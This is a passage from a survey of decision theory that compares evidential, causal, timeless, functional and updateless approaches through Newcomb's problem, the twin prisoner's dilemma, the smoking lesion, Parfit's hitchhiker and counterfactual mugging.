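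Eells is right if the predictor does no better than chance among players whose beliefs and desires match what you know of your own. This is the case for the student in Neal's discussion, who knows that the oracle goes only by what people study. But a predictor might instead follow your reasoning through to its end. You may know every belief and desire you started from and still not know what you will choose until you have finished reasoning. You then still learn something new from your choice, and if the predictor is more than 50.05% reliable among players like you, the formula still favours taking one box.

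A more sweeping proposal, which Ahmed attributes to Frank Ramsey, is that someone deliberating must not treat her possible acts as evidence about anything in her past. Schwarz observes in *A dutch book against CDT?* that this would change what evidential decision theory recommends in Newcomb's problem. Ahmed rejects the proposal for the reason he gives about digestion. If choices have causes, like everything else in nature, there is no reason they should stop being evidence about those causes when you are the one choosing.

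Ahmed uses the tickle defence against most supposed real-life Newcomb problems. According to *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, he accepts only versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Two players can each take $1,000 or leave it, and each receives $1 million if and only if the other leaves the $1,000. If you are more than 50.05% confident that the other player will choose as you do, evidential decision theory tells you to leave the money, and causal decision theory tells you to take it. Bermúdez objects that in a true prisoner's dilemma the players choose independently. Even if he is right that this game shouldn't be called a prisoner's dilemma, a player who believes the choices are linked still has to decide whether to take the money.

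### Counterfactuals that backtrack

A one-boxer can also keep Gibbard and Harper's counterfactual formula but dispute the truth values and probabilities they gave to the counterfactuals in it. Hunter and Richter (1978) did this in *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's paradox* and concluded that Gibbard and Harper's method does not represent rational choice.

*Two-boxing is irrational* shows what is odd about those truth values. Before she decides, a player who trusts the predictor can naturally say both "if I were to take one box, I would get a million" and "if I were to take both, I would get a thousand". Gibbard and Harper must say that the statement about the act she won't perform is false. Ordinary speakers often accept backtracking readings, as Beth does in the roof story, but the paper concedes that Gibbard and Harper may stipulate the reading their formula needs.

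Dorst (2013), in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that counterfactuals support one-boxing even without a special backtracking context. If the predictor is reliable in nearly all the possible worlds close to ours, then it predicts correctly both in the closest world where you take one box and in the closest world where you take both. Given those counterfactuals, one-boxing has the higher expected utility under Gibbard and Harper's formula. Dorst doubts that you could trust the predictor while believing that it errs in many nearby worlds.

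A two-boxer can answer with Lewis's ranking, which keeps the prediction the same in the closest world where you choose differently. If the predictor was right about what you actually do, it is wrong in that world, however good its record.

Lewis did allow backtracking in special contexts. His standard reading supports "if the match hadn't been struck, it wouldn't have lit", but someone looking for an explanation might also say "if the match hadn't lit, it wouldn't have been struck". The second sentence is useless as advice, because wetting a match you wish you hadn't struck will stop it lighting but won't undo the striking. Two-boxers think it is the same mistake to take only one box in order to make it full.

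Horgan (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's problem*, argued that Newcomb's problem is one of the contexts that call for backtracking. He reasoned that the player knows she will very probably act as predicted, and that this knowledge is "act-independent", meaning that it doesn't rely on any evidence about which act she will choose. So when she imagines each act, she can keep the prediction's success fixed and let the contents of the box vary.

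*Against Newcomb* objects that no such knowledge is possible, because you could know that your act matches the prediction only by knowing both. This seems wrong, since if you buy two sealed copies of today's newspaper, you know that their front pages match before you read either. A predictor's long record of success could similarly support the belief that its prediction matches your act. *Against Newcomb* adds that if a mechanism guaranteed the match, you would have nothing left to deliberate about. But you would still have plenty to deliberate about if the mechanism worked through your deliberation.

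Horgan's reply to the charge that backtracking ignores what an agent can bring about depends on the meaning of "power". When the predictor never errs, the two-boxer says that if the opaque box is full, you have the power to get $1,001,000 or $1,000,000, and if it is empty, $1,000 or nothing, so taking both boxes is better in either case. Horgan's one-boxer answers that you know you will not falsify the prediction, whichever act you choose, and so you lack the power to falsify it. On this view, you have only the power to take one box and get a million, or to take both and get a thousand.

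The weak step in Horgan's argument is from "will not" to "cannot". A two-boxer can agree that nobody beats the predictor and still insist that any player could, since she only has to pick up another box. Horgan eventually stopped claiming that one-boxing was the only rational choice. He came to see the problem as a "deep antinomy of practical reason", in which rationality requires following both expected utility and dominance, but the two conflict.

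Accepting the backtracking counterfactuals might not commit you to taking one box. John Martin Fischer argued that a two-boxer can accept them and still rely on dominance, but Carlson (1998) contends in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem* that Fischer's argument fails.

### "More than I would have got"

*Two-boxing is irrational* grants the two-boxer her preferred counterfactuals and asks what she is trying to achieve. She can't say "to get the most money", because she expects one-boxers to get more. She can't say "to get at least a thousand" either, because she believes she would probably get a million if she took one box. Her only remaining answer is "to get more than I would get if I were to take one box", and the paper denies that this can justify anything by itself.

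It allows that such an aim can matter indirectly. A businessman, for example, might want only to do better than his rival would have done in his place. He can make $900,000 easily, $2 million by honest effort or $3 million dishonestly, and he believes the rival would have made $1 million. His odd ambition gives him the ordinary aim of making more than $1 million, which rules out the easy deal but gives him no reason to prefer either of the others. Similarly, a player who has decided on both boxes believes that the opaque one is empty. She thinks that she would get nothing by taking one box, so her ordinary aim is to get more than nothing, but on her evidence one-boxing achieves that too.

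A two-boxer could say that she aims to have the $1,000 she can see in the clear box, and one-boxing doesn't achieve that. The natural reply is that she wants those notes only for what they add to her total, and to say that they add anything she must compare it with what she would otherwise have had. But the smoker's aim of enjoying a cigarette needs no counterfactual, so by the paper's principle she has a reason to smoke, even though her payoffs are the same as the two-boxer's. It is hard to believe that the right choice depends on whether the smaller benefit is of the same kind as the larger one.

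### Putting the decision into the causal model

Spohn had been a convinced two-boxer since 1976, but in his 2012 paper he argues that causal decision theory itself favours one-boxing once the model includes the player's decision as well as her act.

He begins with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers you $10,000 if a brain scan at midnight shows that you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a few hours but do no lasting harm, and the payment doesn't depend on whether you actually drink it. By noon you will have no reason to drink it, and since you can foresee this, it is hard to see how you could intend to.

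Spohn separates the decision, made before midnight, from the drinking. The decision causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking, so the rational decision is to drink. Being truly decided includes refusing to reconsider, so at noon you carry out the decision. If you remove the decision from the causal graph, the correlation it produced remains, and the simplified graph has an arrow from the drinking back to the earlier reading. Spohn treats this as a "shadow arrow", which represents a common cause and involves no backward causation.

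Spohn draws Newcomb's problem the same way, with the player's decision as the common cause of the prediction and the act. Eells had instead placed an unknown common cause behind the decision. In Spohn's model, deciding to take only the opaque box causes the predictor to fill it.

This lets him treat smoking differently. He thinks you should smoke if a gene causes both the desire to smoke and cancer. If the desire itself caused cancer by some route other than smoking, you should not have the desire, and so should not smoke. For him, evidence matters only when the agent's own decision is the common cause.

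Spohn admits that the timing is awkward, since in the usual story you first hear about the boxes after the predictor has acted. He suggests that you may have been committed to one-boxing all along, by being rational, and discover this when you deliberate. Similarly, you have probably long believed that there are no polar bears in Africa without ever considering it.

People do discover commitments like that, but a causal decision theorist can ask what the player should do after the discovery. If she has the commitment, the million is already in the box and she would gain $1,000 by breaking her commitment. If she doesn't, it is too late for forming one to affect the prediction. Causal theorists accept, as Weirich says, that a person who foresees the game should make herself a one-boxer beforehand if she can. For a player who has never thought about the game, Spohn needs her present reasoning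 to count as the decision the predictor responded to.

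## Timeless and functional decision theory: supposing a different output of one's own reasoning

Timeless and functional decision theorists agree with Spohn that the player's reasoning in front of the boxes matters to what the predictor did. The predictor went through the same reasoning beforehand, or something close to it, and the same reasoning leads to the same conclusion. So when the player considers an option, they tell her to suppose that her reasoning and the predictor's version of it both end in choosing that option.

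### Superrationality

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter published a version of the idea in his *Scientific American* column in 1983. He asked twenty acquaintances to choose once, without consulting each other, whether to cooperate with or defect against all nineteen others. In each pairing, two cooperators would earn $3 each, two defectors would earn $1 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator would earn $5 and leave the other with nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the others do. But Hofstadter thought that perfectly rational people who know that the others are perfectly rational too should expect to reach the same answer. Then only two results are possible, $57 each if everybody cooperates and $19 each if everybody defects, so they should cooperate. Hofstadter called this superrationality, but fourteen of the twenty defected.

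His argument works for people who reason alike, but he had no way to determine who does, or what to do when people reason only partly alike. Gary Drescher's *Good and Real* (2006) generalized the idea, arguing that an act can be a means to an end it doesn't cause, and defended one-boxing on that ground. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) then tried to represent the similarity between reasoners in a causal graph.

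### Two calculators and a missing arrow

Using Pearl's graphs requires assuming that once you know all the direct causes of an event, only its effects can tell you more about it. Yudkowsky found a case where this assumption seems to fail.

Two calculators from the same factory, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, are about to multiply 678 by 987. They are too far apart for a signal to pass between them in time. You have inspected each one, transistor by transistor, and they work. You haven't done the multiplication, but you know from a reliable source that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168.

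In the ordinary graph, arrows run from the factory to each calculator and from each calculator to its display. You know everything about both calculators, so according to the graph the displays are independent. If each has a 50% chance of showing 669,186, the graph implies a 25% chance that both do, but the actual chance is 50%. You might pay $1 for a bet that wins $10 if the calculator in Mongolia shows 669,186, and $1 for a bet that wins $10 if the one on Neptune shows 669,168, but you wouldn't pay ten cents for a bet that wins $100 if both displays show those numbers.

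The graph goes wrong because you don't know the product of 678 and 987. Yudkowsky fixes it by adding a node for that product, with an arrow to each display. He warns that the arrows don't mean arithmetic physically acts on the circuits. The node represents your uncertainty about the product, which behaves in the graph much like uncertainty about a common cause.

Newcomb's problem needs the same repair. Let the player be Andy, who is a computer program, or a person whose brain somebody has copied into a computer. At 7 a.m. the predictor copies him, runs the copy through the game and fills the opaque box if the copy takes one box. Andy himself chooses at 8 a.m. To build the timeless diagram:

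1. Draw the ordinary causal graph. Arrows run from Andy's state at 7 a.m. to his own choice and to the copy's choice. Another runs from the copy's choice to the contents of the box, and both the contents and Andy's choice have arrows to the payout.
2. Add a node for the output of Andy's decision computation, which neither Andy nor anyone watching knows yet.
3. Draw one arrow from this node to Andy's choice and another to the copy's.
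4. To evaluate an option, set the new node to that option and work out everything that follows along the arrows.

A causal decision theorist sets Andy's own choice instead, which leaves the copy and the box as they were. If we set the new node to "one box", Andy and his copy both take one box, and Andy gets $1,000,000. If we set it to "two boxes", he gets $1,000.

A predictor may not need an exact copy of Andy. The young Gauss found the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100 without adding them one at a time, and a predictor could likewise reach Andy's conclusion by a shorter route, leaving out details such as the colour of the walls. For a predictor that sometimes errs, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from Andy's output to the prediction and gives it a chance of error. He admits this is somewhat ad hoc, because Pearl's graphs suit physical mechanisms better than relations between mathematical facts.

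Yudkowsky also thinks that people who reject his theory of choice should still use the diagram to predict what happens. Suppose Bob, a causal decision theorist, watches a thousand games and infers the contents of the box from each player's choice. When Bob plays, he weighs his options as if his own choice were unconnected to the prediction. Yudkowsky asks why Bob thinks he is a special case. Bob can reply that he doesn't, and that he believes about himself exactly what an onlooker believes, including that he will take both boxes and find one empty. He cuts the arrow only to work out what his choice would cause.

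Bob could still be drawn into a bad bet, though. Suppose the predictor has filled the opaque box in 63 of 100 games, and a third button takes both boxes and also stakes $100 on that box being full, for a return of $500. If Bob puts the chance of a full box at 63%, the side bet looks worth $215. But only people who take both boxes can press that button, and their opaque boxes are nearly always empty. Bob can avoid the bet by following Joyce's advice to the man in Damascus. He can tell that he is going to take both boxes one way or another, so he should lower the 63% before he chooses. The bet then no longer appeals to him, but a timeless agent doesn't need this extra step.

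### Subjunctive dependence and the formula

When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both "subjunctively depends" on that function, a term Yudkowsky and Soares introduced in 2017. For example, if two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe add 6288 and 1048, both show 7336, so you can learn what one will show by looking at the other.

The calculators' colours do not depend on each other in this way. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colours are correlated, but the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the owner in Paris had bought a green one. Subjunctive dependence does not require a shared history. If aliens had worked out arithmetic for themselves, their calculators would agree with ours. Causal dependence counts as a special case. For example, a scribe who copies down what the Paris calculator shows would have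 written something else if it had shown something else.

Functional decision theory uses subjunctive dependence where causal decision theory uses causal dependence. In Yudkowsky and Soares's notation, slightly simplified, the two rules are

CDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(Dₓ = a))

The symbols mean the following:

- P is the agent's probabilities, G is her graph of what depends on what, and x is what she has observed.
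- a is one of her options, and argmaxₐ picks the option that makes the expression after it as large as possible.
- V is the value of the outcome, and E(V | …) is its expected value given whatever comes after the bar.
- do(…) is Pearl's intervention on a node.
- Act is the agent's physical act, and Obs is her observation.
- Dₓ is the node in G for the output of the FDT rule itself, when its inputs are P, G and x.

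The last item isn't circular, even though the rule refers to its own output. The agent needs only a label for the output, and she can use the label before she knows what the output is. A program can contain a complete description of itself, so it can also contain such a label.

The formulas differ in two ways. CDT sets a physical act, while FDT sets the output of a decision function. A CDT agent also updates her beliefs on the observation x, whereas an FDT agent uses x to select which node to set.

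That second difference is the main change since 2010. Most readers understand timeless decision theory as having an agent update on her observations in the usual way before asking which output would be best. Yudkowsky also put off a full formal statement in 2010 because he wanted to add steps related to the ratifiability test, which the 2017 theory does not include. None of this matters for Newcomb's problem, because the player sees nothing that bears on the prediction.

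FDT takes the graph G as given. Pearl showed how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but nobody has an equivalent method for arrows that start from a mathematical fact. Yudkowsky and Soares call this gap perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

### Boxes, twins and lesions

In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, the opaque box has a 99% chance of being full if the output is set to "one box" and a 1% chance if it is set to "two boxes". The expected values are $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. Evidential decision theory gives the same values, so this problem can't distinguish between the two theories.

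In the twin prisoner's dilemma, which Ahmed accepts as a realistic Newcomb problem, an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms. Each can take $1,000 (defect) or leave it (cooperate), and each gets $1,000,000 if and only if the other cooperates. The agent knows that her twin reasons exactly as she does. The twin's choice takes the place of the prediction in Newcomb's problem, and Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems are the same.

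*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) points out that a causal intervention on one player's act does not change the other player's act. Defecting is then worth $1,000 more whatever the agent believes about her twin, so two causal decision theorists both defect and get $1,000 each. A functional agent intervenes on the output of the reasoning she shares with her twin, which determines both acts. She therefore compares $1,000,000 for mutual cooperation with $1,000 for mutual defection, and cooperates.

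An agent can have reason to cooperate even without a perfect twin. Suppose the other player runs her decision function with probability m and otherwise chooses independently of her. The advantage of cooperating is then 1,000,000m − 1,000, so she should cooperate if m is above one in a thousand. The threshold is much higher with Hofstadter's payoffs, where a functional agent should cooperate only if she thinks that at least a third to a half of the other players share her reasoning, depending on what the rest will do. Given how his acquaintances voted, a functional decision theorist among them could reasonably have defected.

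The smoking lesion is where functional and evidential decision theory are supposed to part. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that people with the lesion value smoking at $1,000 and that people without it slightly dislike smoking. The agent can't tell which group she is in, so she doesn't know which of two decision functions she is running. Suppose that she does in fact want to smoke, and that she gives the lesion a probability of one half. She has a 1% chance of avoiding cancer with the lesion and a 99% chance without it, so refraining is worth

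½ × 10,000 + ½ × 990,000 = 500,000

Setting her function's output to "smoke" adds $1,000 if she has the lesion. If she doesn't have it, a different function controls what she does, so nothing changes. Smoking is therefore worth $500,500. The chance of cancer is the same in both calculations because the lesion doesn't depend on her function's output.

It is hard to picture somebody deliberating without knowing whether she likes smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares agree, calling the problem "badly confused" and recommending that philosophers abandon it. Their better case against evidential decision theory is a blackmail story from Soares and Fallenstein. You have heard a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor who knows the truth sends you a letter. In it, she explains that she sends the letter only if either there are no termites and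 you will pay her $1,000 on reading it, or there are termites and you won't pay.

Once the letter has come, paying is proof that the house is sound, so the evidential theorist pays. The tickle defence can't help her, because paying would still be proof even if she knew her own desires perfectly. A functional decision theorist asks how she would fare if her decision procedure paid in response to such letters. If p is the probability of termites, a payer expects to lose 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p) and a refuser only 1,000,000p, so she refuses. Causal decision theorists also refuse, because paying can't remove termites.

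In 2010 Yudkowsky had used a different medical case, about a gene that makes people chew gum and also gives them fatal throat abscesses. Chewing gum protects against the abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of non-chewers die; among people without it, 8% of chewers and 11% of non-chewers do. In his diagram the gene determines which of two decision computations a person carries out. Setting the output of that computation doesn't alter which one the person carries out, so it can't change whether they have the gene, and a timeless agent chews gum. This case is very close to Neal's altered lesion, which affects reasoning and not desires, and the timeless theory gives the answer Neal thinks is right.

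It also seems to follow that a functional decision theorist shouldn't always take one box. Neal's pollster predicts a player's choice from how others in her group have chosen. If those people don't reason as she does, even an accurate prediction doesn't depend on her decision function, so she should take both boxes. If many of them do, her function helped produce the pollster's figures, and she has some reason to take only one.

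### Signing up in advance

Nozick asked one-boxers to explain how Newcomb's problem differs from the medical cases. Yudkowsky offered an answer that a causal decision theorist can check using her own theory. Suppose she can bind herself to take only one box before the predictor studies her. Doing so would cause the predictor to fill the box, so she expects $990,000 instead of $11,000 and should be willing to pay up to $979,000 to do it. But in the smoking lesion case, she would refuse to bind herself never to smoke, even for free, because it would deprive her of a pleasure without improving her health.

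He also invented a case, Newcomb's Soda, that raises the same problem for the evidential theorist. A clinical trial gives you one of two sodas at random. One creates an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream and comes with $1,000,000, paid later. The other creates an unconscious desire for vanilla and comes with nothing. You then choose an ice cream, and you get $1,000 if you eat vanilla. In earlier trials, 90% of the people who ate each flavour had drunk the matching soda. Once you have drunk your soda, choosing chocolate is evidence that you got the $1,000,000 soda, so the expected payoff is $900,000 for chocolate and $101,000 for vanilla. If you had committed to a flavour before the trial, your choice would have been no evidence about which soda you got, and the expected payoff would have been $501,000 for vanilla and $500,000 for chocolate. An evidential theorist would therefore commit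 to vanilla beforehand if she could, but would choose chocolate after drinking the soda if she had been unable to commit.

Yudkowsky put this case and Newcomb's problem to four friends who had not encountered either problem before. Three took one box and the fourth took two, and all four settled on vanilla, although one said chocolate at first. The sample is small, but the three one-boxers were evidently not following evidential decision theory.

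This does show that Newcomb's problem and the medical cases differ, even for a causal decision theorist. But she can explain the difference without mentioning shared computations, because an early commitment is a cause of the prediction but not of the lesion. To conclude that one-boxing is rational on the day, we also need the premise that if it is rational to bind yourself to an act, it is rational to do it even when you are not bound. Yudkowsky and Soares accept something like this, at least where other people can predict what you will do.

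A causal decision theorist has good reason to deny it. A shopkeeper might pay for a time-locked safe that nobody can open before noon, because a notice about it on the door deters robbers before they come in. That doesn't show that he should refuse to open an ordinary safe when a robber is pointing a gun at him.

Yudkowsky anticipated this reply. Paying to bind yourself usually makes sense if you expect your preferences to change, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast, but the causal agent always prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000 and binds herself only to influence the predictor. Yudkowsky answers that people who decide on the spot to take one box end up as rich as people who committed themselves earlier, so a theory that judges decisions by their outcomes should treat the two alike. The causal theorist says that the people who committed earlier helped bring the money about,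 while those who decided on the spot merely received it. Yudkowsky concedes that his argument "only thinly conceals the root of the disagreement". I think he is right, and that the precommitment argument can't settle what to do once the prediction has been made.

### Who is imagining the impossible?

Yudkowsky and Soares also accuse causal decision theorists of relying on incoherent suppositions. They argue that if you suppose you take one box while the prediction stays the same, you are imagining that your body does something different while your decision function still gives its old output. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048, although the sum is still 7336. An agent who follows causal decision theory and has just lost to a perfect predictor will say that she would have got nothing by taking one box, which describes a game in which the perfect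 predictor was wrong.

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, replies that causal decision theorists don't imagine any such thing. When they ask what would happen if you took one box, they imagine a situation where your decision function also outputs one-boxing. He complains that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss only Pearl's version of causal decision theory. He thinks that even this version plausibly doesn't require impossible suppositions, and that the versions of Lewis, Joyce and Skyrms certainly don't.

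Lewis's account of the closest world supports him. If the function you normally compute outputs "take two boxes", then in the world where a few neurons fire differently and you take one, you have either computed a different function or made a mistake. Both are possible, just as a calculator can break and show 3159. The predictor is wrong in that world, as a 99% accurate predictor sometimes is.

The charge fits functional decision theory better. If a function gives "two boxes" for a certain input, it could no more have given "one box" than 6288 + 1048 could have been 3159, yet a functional agent has to suppose that it did. Yudkowsky admitted in 2010 that every option a timeless agent considers, apart from the one she chooses, involves an impossible world. His defence was that she doesn't yet know which worlds are impossible, whereas the causal agent knowingly imagines two faithful runs of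 one computation giving different results. But the causal agent can instead suppose that one of the runs wasn't faithful.

The complaint that causal agents ignore a connection they have every reason to trust still stands. Yudkowsky suggested that they try taking one box "just one time for curiosity". The box would almost certainly be full, as timeless decision theory implies and contrary to what the causal agent believed she would get by one-boxing. The causal theorist wants a different experiment, in which a force unknown to the predictor presses the one-box button for the agent. The box would then be empty. The predictor can foresee the agent's curiosity in the first experiment but not the outside force in the second. Each experiment therefore assumes one side's view of what to hold fixed, so neither settles the dispute.

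Schwarz also points out that supposing your procedure recommends an act differs from supposing that you do it. If your procedure recommends refusing to pay when a termite letter arrives, and your house is sound, no letter comes and you have nothing to refuse. Functional decision theory therefore evaluates an option partly by what happens in situations where the agent never takes it, so it differs from Gibbard and Harper's formula even when "if I were to refuse" is given a backtracking reading.

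### The act and the policy behind it

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, draw these theories on one kind of graph. In a mechanised graph, every ordinary variable has an extra parent called its mechanism, which determines how the variable responds to its other causes. The mechanism behind a choice is the agent's policy. In Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from the policy to the choice. Another runs from the policy to the mechanism behind the prediction, because the predictor studied what kind of player the agent is.

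An evidential agent conditions on her choice, which is evidence about her policy and therefore about the prediction, so she takes one box. A causal agent sets her choice, which removes the arrow from her policy to her choice. The prediction then stays the same whatever she chooses, so she takes both boxes. A functional agent sets the policy itself, which changes both the prediction and the choice, so she takes one box.

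This is not enough for the twin prisoner's dilemma. In MacDermott and colleagues' version, the two players are programs with identical source code, and a computer compiles each one separately. If we physically intervene on the first player's compiled program, the second player's stays the same. To change both, we have to suppose that their shared source code compiles differently everywhere. MacDermott and colleagues call a graph with arrows for this kind of dependence logical-causal.

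| What the agent does in the graph | Newcomb's problem | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on her act | One box | Cooperate |
| Sets her act | Two boxes | Defect |
| Sets her policy, physical arrows only | One box | Defect |
| Sets her policy, logical arrows included | One box | Cooperate |

The last row is functional decision theory. The row above it shows that an agent can one-box without supposing anything mathematically impossible. She only has to suppose that her policy was already different when the predictor looked, which is an ordinary change to the past. A causal decision theorist will object, as she did to the argument from precommitment, that the agent's earlier policy is no longer up to the agent. Only the twin case needs arrows from a mathematical fact, because neither twin physically influences the other.

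The four rows also require different kinds of evidence. For an evidential agent, you could watch similar people play and record how they did. For a causal agent, you would run a randomised trial, assigning acts to players in a way the predictor couldn't foresee. For the third row, you would assign policies at random before the predictor arrived. No one knows what trial would provide this evidence for functional decision theory, since the experimenter would have to change what a piece of source code compiles into everywhere at once.

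MacDermott and colleagues therefore suggest a fifth option, conditioning on the policy. This needs only observed frequencies and recommends taking one box and cooperating. It should also recommend refusing to pay when the termite letter arrives, because having a policy of paying is no evidence about termites. They think it is probably an adequate substitute for functional decision theory, since the two seem to disagree only about problems that philosophers suspect are badly defined, such as the smoking lesion.

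## Updateless decision theory: choosing a policy before seeing the evidence

An agent who has already seen the result of a prediction about her may gain nothing by supposing that her reasoning had come out differently. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of Derek Parfit's hitchhiker story, a man is dying in a desert when a driver stops. She will take him to the city if he agrees to withdraw $1,000 there and give it to her. She can't enforce the agreement once they arrive, but she can detect lies with 99% accuracy. For the hitchhiker, dying would be as bad as losing $1,000,000. He says he will pay, she believes him, and he is now at a cash machine in the city, deciding whether he should pay.

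A causal decision theorist keeps the money, because paying can't rescue him from a desert he has already left. An evidential decision theorist keeps it too, because he already knows he is safe, and paying would only be evidence that he is $1,000 poorer. Even a timeless decision theorist keeps it if he starts by updating on what he sees. When he supposes that his reasoning ends in "refuse", he treats his arrival in the city as settled, so he still imagines himself there with his money. If such people can foresee in the desert that they will refuse, they can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves nearly all of them behind.

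Suppose that the driver is also right about 99% of honest people. Seen from the desert, the prospects of someone who would pay are

0.99 × (−1,000) + 0.01 × (−1,000,000) = −10,990

and those of someone who would refuse are

0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × (−1,000,000) = −990,000

Many people feel that the hitchhiker should pay, but that may be because he owes the driver his life. If he cares about keeping his word, even a causal decision theorist can tell him to pay. The story separates the theories only if he cares about nothing except his money and his survival.

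### Transparent boxes

Gary Drescher's *Good and Real* describes a version of Newcomb's problem with the same structure but no debt of gratitude. Both boxes are transparent, and you see that both are full. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the large box if and only if it predicted that you would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both full.

Most people would now take both. But there are two things you might have seen and two things you might do in each case, which makes four policies. Against a 99% accurate predictor they are worth the following:

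| If the large box is full | If the large box is empty | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the $1,000 | Take the $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Leave the $1,000 | Leave the $1,000 | $990,000 |
| Take the $1,000 | Take the $1,000 | $11,000 |
| Take the $1,000 | Leave the $1,000 | $10,010 |

The best policy beats the policy of always taking both boxes by $979,010, and the two hitchhikers' results differ by the same amount. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the two problems are equivalent, and the arithmetic supports this. The ride corresponds to the million, and paying the driver corresponds to leaving the $1,000. They wonder why some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes. Perhaps people focus on the death in the hitchhiker problem and on the money in the other, or perhaps cheating a rescuer feels worse than outwitting a predictor.

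They also point out that an evidential decision theorist would pay not to see the boxes. Blindfolded, she faces the ordinary Newcomb problem, where she takes one box and expects $990,000, compared with $11,000 if she sees the boxes. The blindfold is therefore worth up to $979,000 to her if the predictor will take it into account. Yudkowsky and Soares find it alarming that a rational agent should expect true information to harm her.

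The predictor's rule needs careful wording. In some versions, the predictor fills the large box if it predicts that the player will take only that box. A player could then make any prediction wrong by adopting the last policy in the table, taking one box if the large one is empty and both if it is full. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by making accurate predictions depend on the player's policy rather than her act. Drescher's predictor meets this condition because it predicts only how she would respond to one particular sight.

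### Wei Dai's proposal

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) sets out a general way to reach the one-boxing answer. Dai asks you to imagine that you are a program, S, which takes all your memories and perceptions as input and must return an output. The world is a larger program that runs S, possibly in several places. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the world program runs S once when the predictor models you and again when you choose.

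For each output you might return, you work out how the world would run if S returned that output for that input. You may not know which program the world is, so you start with a list of candidates and give each a probability that you never revise. An agent who updates would rule out every world where her present observation doesn't occur, but you keep those worlds and count any difference your output for this input makes in them. Dai's theory became known as updateless decision theory.

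The 2009 version chose an output only for the input it received. In February 2010 Dai changed it to choose a whole policy, meaning an output for every possible input. For example, suppose two copies of an agent wake up in rooms numbered 1 and 2, and each gets $10 if one presses button A and the other presses button B. The copy in room 1 can't find the best response to "1" without knowing how the other copy responds to "2". If both copies choose a whole policy by the same method, they can settle on "A in room 1, B in room 2".

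In symbols, the value of a policy π is

U(π) = P(w₁) × u(w₁, π) + … + P(wₙ) × u(wₙ, π)

where w₁ to wₙ are the ways the world might be, P is the agent's probability before she has observed anything (her prior), and u(w₁, π) is the value of how the first world turns out if she follows the policy. She finds the policy with the highest value and then does whatever it prescribes for what she has in fact seen.

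An updateless agent still uses evidence. In one of Dai's examples, an urn holds five red and five white balls, and the agent must state a probability of red before each draw. Her score depends on how much probability she gave to the colour drawn. The best policy over all possible orders of drawing is to state the proportion of red among the remaining balls, as ordinary updating recommends.

Will MacAskill, the philosopher who wrote *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), thought that judging choices by the prior would have absurd results. Suppose you expect to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but then taste both and prefer hummus. MacAskill suggested that the prior favours avocado. Abram Demski, a researcher who defends the updateless approach, replied that the policy with the best prospects is "eat whichever I turn out to like", which prescribes hummus. Choosing a policy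 leads to a different choice from updating only when what you would do after one observation affects what happens in worlds where you observe something else, as it can when someone predicts your behaviour.

### Two separate questions

An agent has to decide whether to update on her observations and, separately, which kind of supposition to use. MacDermott and colleagues combine two answers to the first question with three to the second, which gives six theories:

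| | Transparent boxes, both full | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential, updating | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Causal, updating | Two boxes | Defect |
| Functional, updating | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Evidential, updateless | One box | Cooperate |
| Causal, updateless | One box | Defect |
| Functional, updateless | One box | Cooperate |

With transparent boxes, the choice depends only on whether the agent updates on what it sees. As in the ordinary Newcomb problem, the agent can therefore take one box without supposing any dependence between computations. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, neither twin observes anything that could make updating relevant, so only the kind of supposition matters.

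The agent must both stop updating on the evidence and choose among policies. If she ranks policies but still assumes the large box is full, the policy of taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 and ranks highest.

The 2017 version of functional decision theory belongs in the last row. Its agent sees a full box and asks what would follow if her decision function returned "two boxes" when she saw a full box. She concludes that the predictor would probably have left the box empty, so she would never have seen it full. She therefore leaves the $1,000. Dai's theory has the same two features, and some researchers have built versions of it that search for proofs about their own outputs.

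### Paying for a coin that has already landed

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a case in which, unlike the hitchhiker, you are asked to pay without having received anything. Omega, an honest being who can predict what you would do, tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay $100 on tails. The coin landed tails, and Omega asks for the $100.

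Before the toss, a policy of refusing is worth nothing. A policy of paying is worth

½ × (−100) + ½ × 10,000 = 4,950

After the toss, paying gets you nothing. Nesov rules out the usual ways around this. You hadn't heard of the game before the coin landed, so you had no chance to commit to paying. You will never meet Omega again. The coin is deterministic, so there is no parallel world where it landed heads and another version of you is $10,000 richer.

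Causal and evidential decision theorists refuse to pay, as does a timeless decision theorist who updates on the coin. An updateless agent pays because she still weighs heads at its prior probability of one half, even after learning that the coin landed tails.

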